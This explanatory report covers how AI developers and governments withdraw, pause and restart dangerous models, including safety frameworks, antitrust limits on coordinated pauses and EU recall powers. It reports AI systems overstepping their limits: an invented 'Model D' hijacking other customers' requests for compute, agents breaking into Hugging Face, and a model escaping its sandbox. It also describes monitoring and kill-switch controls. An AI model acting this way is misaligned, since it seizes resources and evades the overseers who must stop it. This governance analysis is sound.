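The company first lists possible threats and traces each to a specific weakness. A team from security, AI development, legal and communications, with outside specialists, then writes a plan that sets triggers for action and names who decides. In the paper's example, the threat is a model that makes biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used the same methods to design a harmless organism. The company then calls an emergency meeting and decides whether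 to keep the model running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else back to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

During monitoring and analysis, a security operations center, a team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock, collects usage logs, results from new tests of the model, complaints and news reports. It sorts the resulting alerts into real incidents, harmless events such as authorized tests, and false alarms, then ranks the real incidents and passes the serious ones to senior managers. Because staff who see too many false alarms stop taking alerts seriously, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown.

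Execution begins once the team has confirmed a serious incident. The team alerts the government and any rivals whose models may have the same fault, and applies the corrections. Some corrections contain the harm and others repair its cause. Closing the pathogen designer's account contains the harm, unless the design has already circulated. Even then, retraining the model to refuse such requests is worthwhile, because another user may make one. By the end of this stage, the company should have restricted the model and moved customers to a substitute.

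During recovery and follow-up, the company tests its repair, ideally with outside auditors, and decides whether to restore the model. It also notifies customers, offers refunds where appropriate and works out why its threat list missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, but they leave the exact requirements as an open research question. Three years later, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that gave a complete account of when a stopped system may start again.

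### Preparing for an emergency shutdown

Shutting down a model can break every product that depends on it, and O'Brien and colleagues think this could cost lives in some industries. They therefore want developers and safety-critical customers to agree beforehand on fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. They would write this requirement into contracts, though they concede that a customer may sign and never build a proper backup. For a few decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they think it may be safer to limit AI's involvement from the start than to rely on a fallback.

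Contracts can also pressure a developer to switch a dangerous model back on. Many promise a minimum amount of time in service, so the pressure grows with every hour of an outage. The paper recommends that developers include an exception for emergencies and settle refund terms before releasing a model.

Developers must also be able to act quickly. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A filter that stops a model from describing a new pathogen has to work automatically, because by the time a person reviews the answer, the user has it. For decisions that need human judgment, the plan should cover what happens when senior managers can't be reached. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to stop it. Restarting can require far more people. After AstraZeneca paused a COVID-19 vaccine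 trial in 2020, it needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume.

Giving many people the power to stop something doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. An engineer with the authority to withdraw a model from millions of customers has far more reason to hesitate than those riders did.

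Commercial pressure also discourages a company from withdrawing a model, and the company may test less before release because it expects to correct problems later. The paper's suggested remedies include penalties for failing to withdraw a dangerous model and a shared insurance fund, like those that shipowners run, to cover part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw one. The fund's advantage is that it makes withdrawal cheaper for a company even if its rivals withdraw nothing. But it might make members more careless before release, unless it refuses to pay for dangers that ordinary testing would have caught.

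### Models the developer doesn't control

O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposal to models for which the developer, or a partner such as a cloud company, still controls access. They consider the restrictions largely unenforceable for open-weight models, and stolen models present the same problem.

The proposal's appendix offers a partial remedy. Most large-scale use of AI, including open-weight AI, runs on computers that cloud companies own. Those companies could help trace a harmful model to the customer running it and switch it off, much as web hosts shut down sites that sell illegal drugs. This could have worked against a business renting out WizardLM-2 from a cloud data center, but not against someone running a compressed copy on a laptop.

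### One invented incident

The paper's most detailed scenario concerns "Model D", a language model with internet access that has been on sale for a week. A user asks one running copy to develop a drug that works against all viruses. To get more computing power, the copy hacks into the channel that carries other customers' requests and replaces some of them with pieces of its own project.

**Preparation.** The company has set its system to automatically cut off everyone except an approved list of essential customers if users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. It has also given the night shift a written emergency plan.

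**Monitoring and analysis.** Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of responses have nothing to do with the question. Over the next hour, the share rises to 30%. Most responses go straight into other software, and only about one in ten of the bad ones reaches a person who can complain. If the limit counts complaints as a share of all responses, it takes effect when

30% × 1/10 = 3%

Nearly a third of the service has failed before the automatic limit takes effect, even if everyone who sees a bad answer reports it. A real company would want a second signal, such as an automated check that answers match their questions.

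**Execution.** The approved customers stay connected and keep getting some wrong answers. This exposes them to the fault but lets the staff see that all the strange responses involve biology. By 5 a.m. the staff have concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking them. The team also alerts its government contacts and the cloud providers.

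**Recovery and follow-up.** Investigators find that Model D itself did the hacking. The company keeps it off and cancels further training. It won't bring back an earlier model until it has checked that model for the same behavior. OpenAI could have taken the same precaution when it chose which version of GPT-4o to restore. The company also warns other developers and pushes for industry-wide limits on models trained with more than 70% of the computing power used for Model D. Existing models above that threshold would not have internet access, and companies would not release new ones until a suitable test existed.

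A partly similar incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and according to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The fictional team took about four hours to stop Model D, though the attacker in that scenario never left the company's own service. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test, so a response plan that covered only released models would not have applied to them.

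### Who else should be able to stop a model

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that O'Brien and colleagues deal mainly with how companies should organize themselves, and calls for much more work on the technical side. Planning to remove a dangerous ability is easier than removing it without damaging the rest of the model. Their 2023 paper acknowledges that training with human feedback only steers a model away from dangerous answers, so the ability remains and a jailbreak can still bring it out.

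Perez, a law professor, disagrees more about who should have the power to stop a system. O'Brien and colleagues put one team at the developer in charge and ask its partners to cooperate. Perez argues that control over an AI agent is already divided. One company may have trained the model, while another runs the servers and a third supplies the tools the agent uses. If one part is switched off, the agent may keep working through the others, and it may try to get around the stop. Perez therefore wants a legal duty to maintain a way of stopping the system at each of these places, plus backups in case the stop fails.

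His evidence comes from 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. He found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the legal or institutional power to act in cases of false information and economic harm, and mostly the technical means in cases of physical harm and AI agents. Two language models classified the incidents, and public reports may leave out quiet corrections, so the 80% is rough. The split still suggests that a better plan would help most with chatbots, while developers of agents may first have to build a way to stop them.

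*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that governments should also be able to shut down a data center that is running a rogue AI or supporting a large cyberattack. This is fairly simple as long as the AI stays inside data centers. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would make an off switch compulsory.

### Exercises and the first days

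*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies regularly practice their plans in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented emergency. It also recommends approving outside experts in advance and reviewing incidents without assigning blame, so that the people closest to a mistake will describe it honestly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for separate playbooks for developers, the businesses that use their models, and regulators.

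RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games that the American research organization ran between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acting as government policymakers struggled to work out who was behind an attack soon enough to respond. The scenario was a Chinese influence campaign, so the games are only indirect evidence about withdrawing models. But the staff in the Model D scenario also misjudged who was responsible, and shut the model down before they found out.

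AI companies also hold exercises, but perhaps not the kind O'Brien and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of potential scenarios. However, Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives are planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, and that the work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. This would help a company prepare for a hearing more than it would help staff on duty at night decide whether to turn off a model. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press (2024) found no clear, actionable response plan in the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

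Deciding who should do what in the first days after an incident is harder. The developer has the logs and understands the model best, but it also has the most to lose, so it shouldn't be the final judge of what happened. It could preserve the evidence, including the exact version of the model, and write a preliminary report that separates what it observed from what it infers. An independent evaluator with the same evidence could then challenge that account. Officials would decide whether to cut off access, because technical expertise can't settle how to weigh security against harm to customers.

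The Fable 5 order followed almost none of this, and outside review of Amazon's report came only after the order. An independent review would have taken longer, which matters if an attack is close. While the evaluator works, a developer could impose a short, limited restriction, such as routing all cybersecurity requests to an older model.

### Pausing together

The 2023 paper had no full answer to the problem of competition. If one company withdraws a model, its customers may move to a rival whose model has the same fault. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a way for companies to stop together, which Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, outlines:

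1. Evaluators test leading models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it and the other developers are told.
3. The others pause development of similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds agreed on in advance.

The scheme mainly covers development, but companies could apply the same steps to models already deployed. It would suit cases like the two equally dangerous models described earlier.

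The main obstacle is antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead explains that the risk depends on how companies design the pause. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect rivals to follow. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training for six months, and no company did. A formal agreement carries the highest risk. A third option is for each company to contract separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, although one company's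 failed test would still hold back another's product.

The features that would make a pause credible, such as binding commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that the pause protects the public may not help. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves. Felstead thinks a court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to spend years litigating the question.

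In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued, claiming that the companies had made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons. Public statements of support are much weaker evidence of a deal than a signed contract, but the suit shows how quickly a coordinated pause could end up in court.

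US antitrust officials have been unenthusiastic about an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests companies face less antitrust risk when they share technical warnings. A 2014 policy statement already told businesses that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

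Much of what O'Brien and colleagues ask of competitors falls on the safer side of that line. A developer that finds a dangerous fault could warn its rivals and describe the test that reveals it, and each rival could decide independently whether to withdraw its own model. Another of the paper's scenarios is riskier because companies and regulators hold emergency meetings to discuss whether other models on the market should also be withdrawn. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another, but he considers it the least likely of his solutions to happen soon.

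## What developers' safety frameworks say about de-deployment

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to decide in advance when they would withdraw a model. The obvious place for that decision is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards and what it will do if those safeguards are missing. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American research organization that tests AI models.

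The frameworks use "de-deployment" to mean taking a released model out of service because its risk is too high. Anthropic used to promise this in one specific situation but dropped the promise in February 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI published an additional framework whose listed steps for responding to an incident do not include withdrawing a model.

### Holding back a model and withdrawing one

METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to halt deployment plans if a dangerous ability appeared before the safeguards for it were ready. Eight had a similar commitment to halt development. The table covers seven large developers. The last five rows describe the versions METR compared in December 2025, and some companies may have revised theirs since. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

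| Framework | Dangers covered | Trigger | Action named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | A model that can automate AI research, in two competitive situations | Delay development and deployment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" ability without sufficient safeguards, or "Critical" ability | Hold back release; at Critical, halt development too |
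| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | A "critical capability level" reached before mitigations are ready | Halt deployment and development plans |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Halt deployment plans and stop development |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | A tracked ability without adequate mitigations | Halt deployment and development plans |
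| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | A critical threshold crossed without safeguards | Halt deployment plans |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Dangerous ability without adequate mitigations | Halt deployment plans |

A promise to halt deployment plans mostly concerns models that haven't been released. One could stretch it to cover released models, since a company that hosts a model is still deploying it as long as the model answers requests. But each company interprets its own policy, and the narrower reading is less burdensome for the company.

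The distinction matters because some faults are discovered only after release, such as the GPT-4o update's flattery of users and a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

The companies also differ in how firmly they commit. Meta says it "will stop development" if it cannot reduce a critical risk, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

Most past withdrawals had nothing to do with the dangers in the table. Meta closed Galactica's demo over invented science, and Google took Gemma out of AI Studio over a false accusation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the additional document from May 2026, has a "harmful manipulation" category that seems closer to the GPT-4o case, but it is meant for influence operations and election interference. The framework's example of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas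 the lawsuits over GPT-4o allege separate tragedies spread over many months. Cohere, a smaller developer outside the table, does list child sexual exploitation, which was the concern with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Anthropic says it handles other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Keeping a framework about catastrophes short is reasonable, but a usage policy sets rules for customers and doesn't commit the company to withdraw anything.

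### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy set capability thresholds, each with required safeguards. Before 2026, Anthropic planned to try interim measures first if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards in place. If those measures failed, it would de-deploy the model and substitute one below the threshold.

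This promise specified a trigger and an action, and the substitute meant that customers would still have a service. It also implied that the model could return once a known set of safeguards was in place. Nobody outside the company could have enforced it, though. Anthropic (2026) called the policy voluntary when it announced version 3.0.

That version was a comprehensive rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organization, says the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that such a pause could make the world less safe, because if one careful company stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. So the policy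 now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

That argument is much stronger for pausing development than for withdrawing one model. A company that replaces its newest model with the previous one still has products, revenue and a research program. Some customers would leave for a rival, and that would raise the overall risk if the rival's model was about as capable and worse protected. FAR.AI's tests of rival models showed that this is a real possibility. But Anthropic could have addressed it by attaching a condition to its de-deployment promise instead of dropping the promise.

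### What version 3 kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It contains no commitment to de-deploy a model, replace it with a weaker one or delete its weights. The firmest commitments left are in an appendix about competitors, and two of them involve a delay:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
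- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

"Highly capable" covers only models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The second test is demanding. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

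Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that any of its models has crossed this line. Until one of them does, neither delay applies, however much a model might help with a biological weapon. None of the policy's four thresholds covers cybersecurity, so the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak fell outside them.

Under the first commitment, Anthropic's delay lasts until it has the strong safety argument or "no longer believe[s]" that it has a significant lead. The second condition is odd because a rival's progress could end the delay without anyone making the model safer, though it is consistent with Anthropic's reasoning about racing.

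Anthropic says that in any other situation it "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment, a point it clarified in April 2026 in version 3.1 of its safety framework. A pause in deployment could include switching off a model already on sale, but Anthropic has not said what would lead it to do that.

One Anthropic commitment is relevant to models already in use. For models that could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers". This gives customers on older models a minimum level of protection, but Anthropic could meet it without ever moving those models to its newest classifier.

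### Who decides, and how quickly

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions through Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to publish these every three to six months, and each must cover every publicly available model and explain whether the model's benefits justify its risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models are just as risky, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

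Anthropic's regular reports review its deployed models, which is useful because a finding that an old model's risks were unjustified would be a strong reason to withdraw it. However, Anthropic sets no deadline for acting on such a finding. Its rules for extra analyses between reports cover new models that are significantly more capable or riskier, but not new jailbreaks of old models. If someone found such a jailbreak the week after a report, an early response would depend on Anthropic choosing to act.

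The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. The officer could use that review to make sure contracts require cloud partners to switch off a model when Anthropic does, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a Critical ability must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, vital systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack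 when given only a goal.

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, including those behind the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI approves a model under it, staff record why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. This record comes close to listing reasons for withdrawal in advance, but the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to act if one of the conditions occurs. OpenAI promises to investigate incidents, contain the problem and fix the root cause. Containment could include withdrawing a model, and a separate response plan covers the details.

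### Did OpenAI rewrite its framework after Hugging Face?

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said only that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to combine its safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* covered the post in mid-August 2026, five weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both headlines described the change as a rewrite.

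OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its safety framework by early December. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it declared GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach the existing framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would become a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

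OpenAI's practices have changed much more than its published rules. In August, it admitted that it had not been monitoring all the training and test runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

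If monitors report that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI's new system gives staff 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue, so an ambiguous warning leads to a pause. In the Model D scenario, by contrast, the automatic cutoff came only after almost a third of the service had failed.

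OpenAI has also built a central off switch for its research systems. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, every research task has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from a service called Control Room before it produces output. Staff or an automated monitor can withdraw that permission, which stops output within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, every request is blocked until it recovers.

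These rules and tools apply to OpenAI's own training and testing. The company could adapt them to models that customers use, but a 30-minute rule would be much harder to follow there, because a false alarm might cut off thousands of businesses. A milder automatic response would be more realistic, such as sending suspicious requests to an older model while staff investigate.

### Retirement terms that allow a quick exit

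A company's ordinary customer terms may let it withdraw a model quickly even if its safety framework has no clause on withdrawal. OpenAI's usual notice periods have a safety exception, under which it promises developers only "as much notice as reasonably possible". There is no minimum, so OpenAI could switch off a model the same day.

OpenAI's list of retired models suggests that the company rarely needs this exception. None of the entries from 2025 or 2026 gives safety as the reason. The shortest notice in those entries was 87 days, for the coding model `codex-mini-latest`, which OpenAI shut down in February 2026. Even preview models, which OpenAI may retire with about two weeks' notice, got around three months.

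The list covers only API retirements, so it leaves out rollbacks such as the reversal of the flattering GPT-4o update. But it shows that for at least two years, OpenAI has not publicly used its right to retire an API model early for safety.

The exception protects OpenAI from complaints by customers whose software stops working. It gives those customers' users no assurance that OpenAI will act, because it allows the company to withdraw a model without requiring it to. Anthropic's old de-deployment clause did commit the company to act, though only in a narrow set of circumstances. To be useful in an emergency, a framework would need both a commitment to withdraw the model and an exception to the notice period. A company that had promised to withdraw a model but owed its customers six months' notice would have to break one of those promises.

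### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

OpenAI has stopped and restarted its own models several times in 2026, which gives some idea of how it decides that a model can return. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, made the first such episode public. OpenAI had given some employees a new model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. It got around its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to limit what it could reach, and failed in other ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't captured.

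OpenAI paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, and let users see and control more of what the model was doing. It also began monitoring the model's full sequence of actions (its trajectory). This can catch problems that no single step reveals, such as gathering a password in one step and using it an hour later.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and staff judged the rest to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and when it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

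The process was careful in many respects, and OpenAI deserves credit for describing it. But the public learned about the pause only after OpenAI had ended it, and OpenAI had not published beforehand which tests the model would have to pass.

A day after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It had deliberately left the new deployment safeguards off in the test involved, which was meant to measure the models' hacking ability. The two announcements therefore don't contradict each other, but a decision that a model is safe to use again has to specify the setting, because safeguards that justify letting employees use a model have no effect in a test that runs without them.

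### What must be true before a model returns

Companies' safety frameworks specify when to stop but contain hardly anything about when to start again. They often describe dangerous abilities in detail, but their conditions for resuming tend to be that risk is "sufficiently minimized" or "acceptable". This leaves the company to decide what those words mean once it already wants to resume.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by writing it. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it kept much of its work on the model paused while it tightened security. On September 1, it declared Astra Critical and described the safeguards required at that level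 in the same post. The threshold had been in the framework since April 2025, so OpenAI had sixteen months before the August announcement to publish a draft, though it could fairly say that nobody can write detailed safeguards for an ability nobody has seen.

OpenAI's other pauses this year followed a similar pattern, in which the company worked out the conditions while the pause was under way:

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Changes and conditions before resuming |
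|---|---|---|
| Employees' use of the long-horizon model | Weeks | New tests, retraining, trajectory monitoring, and more visibility and control for users |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, after the Hugging Face attack | Varied, with many still off on August 18 | A more secure way to run code, then a separate decision on each workload |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
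| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | Smaller runs first, to gather evidence of aligned behavior |
| Training of the most capable models, after one reached an outside chatbot on September 20 | 11 days | No live internet access during training |

The 11-day figure comes from *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site ITHome. The last condition is the easiest for outsiders to understand, because OpenAI removed the connection the model had misused. "Evidence of aligned behavior" is much harder to judge without knowing how much evidence OpenAI wanted.

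Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose plan for coordinated pauses came up earlier, would set a higher bar for resuming than for stopping. Written as a rule, a developer withdraws a model when its estimated risk *r* rises above a limit *s*, and restores it only when

*r* < *q*, where *q* is lower than *s*

The gap between the two limits is useful because risk estimates are noisy. Suppose a company withdraws a model when more than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeed. With only one limit, a model withdrawn at 5.1% could return after a trivial fix or a lucky retest brought the rate down to 4.9%. If *q* is 1%, the company has to make a real improvement before the model can return.

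Under this rule, two equally risky models could get different treatment. Gray Swan's chemical weapons results were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. With these invented limits, Google would have to withdraw its model. OpenAI could leave its model up, but if it had already withdrawn the model, 1.4% would be too high to bring it back. One defense of this difference is that a developer that has withdrawn a model has already misjudged it once, so its next estimate deserves less trust.

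A stricter limit also requires more testing. If a safeguard fails each independent test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure, a company needs 59 tests if the safeguard fails 5% of the time and 299 if it fails 1% of the time. A small set of replays, like the one OpenAI used for its long-horizon model, isn't enough to distinguish a good safeguard from a mediocre one. With 20 replays, a safeguard that misses one serious action in ten still has a 12% chance of a perfect record.

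Replaying more old incidents wouldn't be enough. OpenAI found that improving a model's performance on tests built from real incidents led to safer behavior in use. But once a company trains a model to pass those tests, a good score partly shows that the training worked on familiar problems. The company would also need some tests that its training team had never seen, preferably from outside.

The strongest argument against strict requirements for returning a model to use is that they could make companies slower to stop. OpenAI's staff can follow the 30-minute rule partly because restarting a research task is easy. If every pause meant weeks of testing and an outside review, they would have a reason to dismiss the alarm. The requirements should depend on what went wrong. A false alarm should need little more than an explanation, while a model that broke out of its sandbox should have to meet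 the stricter limit.

Good limits are easier to write for the theft of model weights than for deception or unauthorized action, which have no equivalent of RAND's scale of security levels from 1 to 5. Anthropic refers to level 4 of that scale in its industry recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has acknowledged that more research is needed on which precautions are adequate. Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists of safeguards because it found them too rigid, and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make. That approach is sensible for abilities nobody has seen yet, but less convincing for a model that has already failed, because the company then knows at least one thing the model must stop doing.

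OpenAI's newest process could partly address how a withdrawn model returns to use. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review to move up a stage. If OpenAI also moved a withdrawn model back down a stage, the model would have to pass that review again, with the incident added to the evidence, and employees could use it before the public did. OpenAI would still have to publish what the review requires. It currently says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions.

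## Laws that let governments order a withdrawal

Under a safety framework, the company that sells a model decides whether to withdraw it. When the US government wanted Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it had no law written for that purpose and used export controls. The European Union has had such a law in force since August 2026, and a bill in Congress would give the United States one. Other governments have blocked AI services under privacy and online content laws, sometimes within days.

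### The EU's power over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules itself through its AI Office. Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

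Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of the main provision, the Commission may request three kinds of measure from a developer where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documentation and copyright
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from a highly capable model
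- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The EU AI Act takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product safety law. For AI systems, it defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting back or disabling what customers already have. The developer of a hosted model can do both by shutting off access. With an open-weight model, the developer can stop supplying the files but can't get back or disable copies that people have already downloaded.

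The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a withdrawal request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. The Commission cannot switch off the servers itself, so a company willing to pay the fine could keep the model running for a while.

The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but the line about withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, the text requires less evidence for the harshest measure than for a milder one. A company could argue in court that a recall without an evaluation was not "necessary and appropriate", and would probably have a good case.

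### The steps before a recall

The European Commission would normally start by asking the developer for documents and information under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act. It can fine the developer for a false or incomplete answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

If the answers aren't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. It first consults a board of member state representatives, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert.

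The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for testers to have the model's weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the testers tried. Such testing would avoid the main weakness of the Fable 5 dispute, in which the public evidence about rival models came from Anthropic's own tests.

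The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Most cases that get this far will probably end in a binding offer, since that spares the company a recall and the Commission a lawsuit.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests the developer has broken the act. The rule has been in force since August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

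An urgent order therefore requires an apparent breach as well as a danger. A jailbreak alone is not a breach, since any developer's safeguards can fail. To stop a model like Fable 5 with such an order, the Commission would have to argue that the developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk properly. That is easier to argue if the company ignored a warning than if it had only just learned of the jailbreak.

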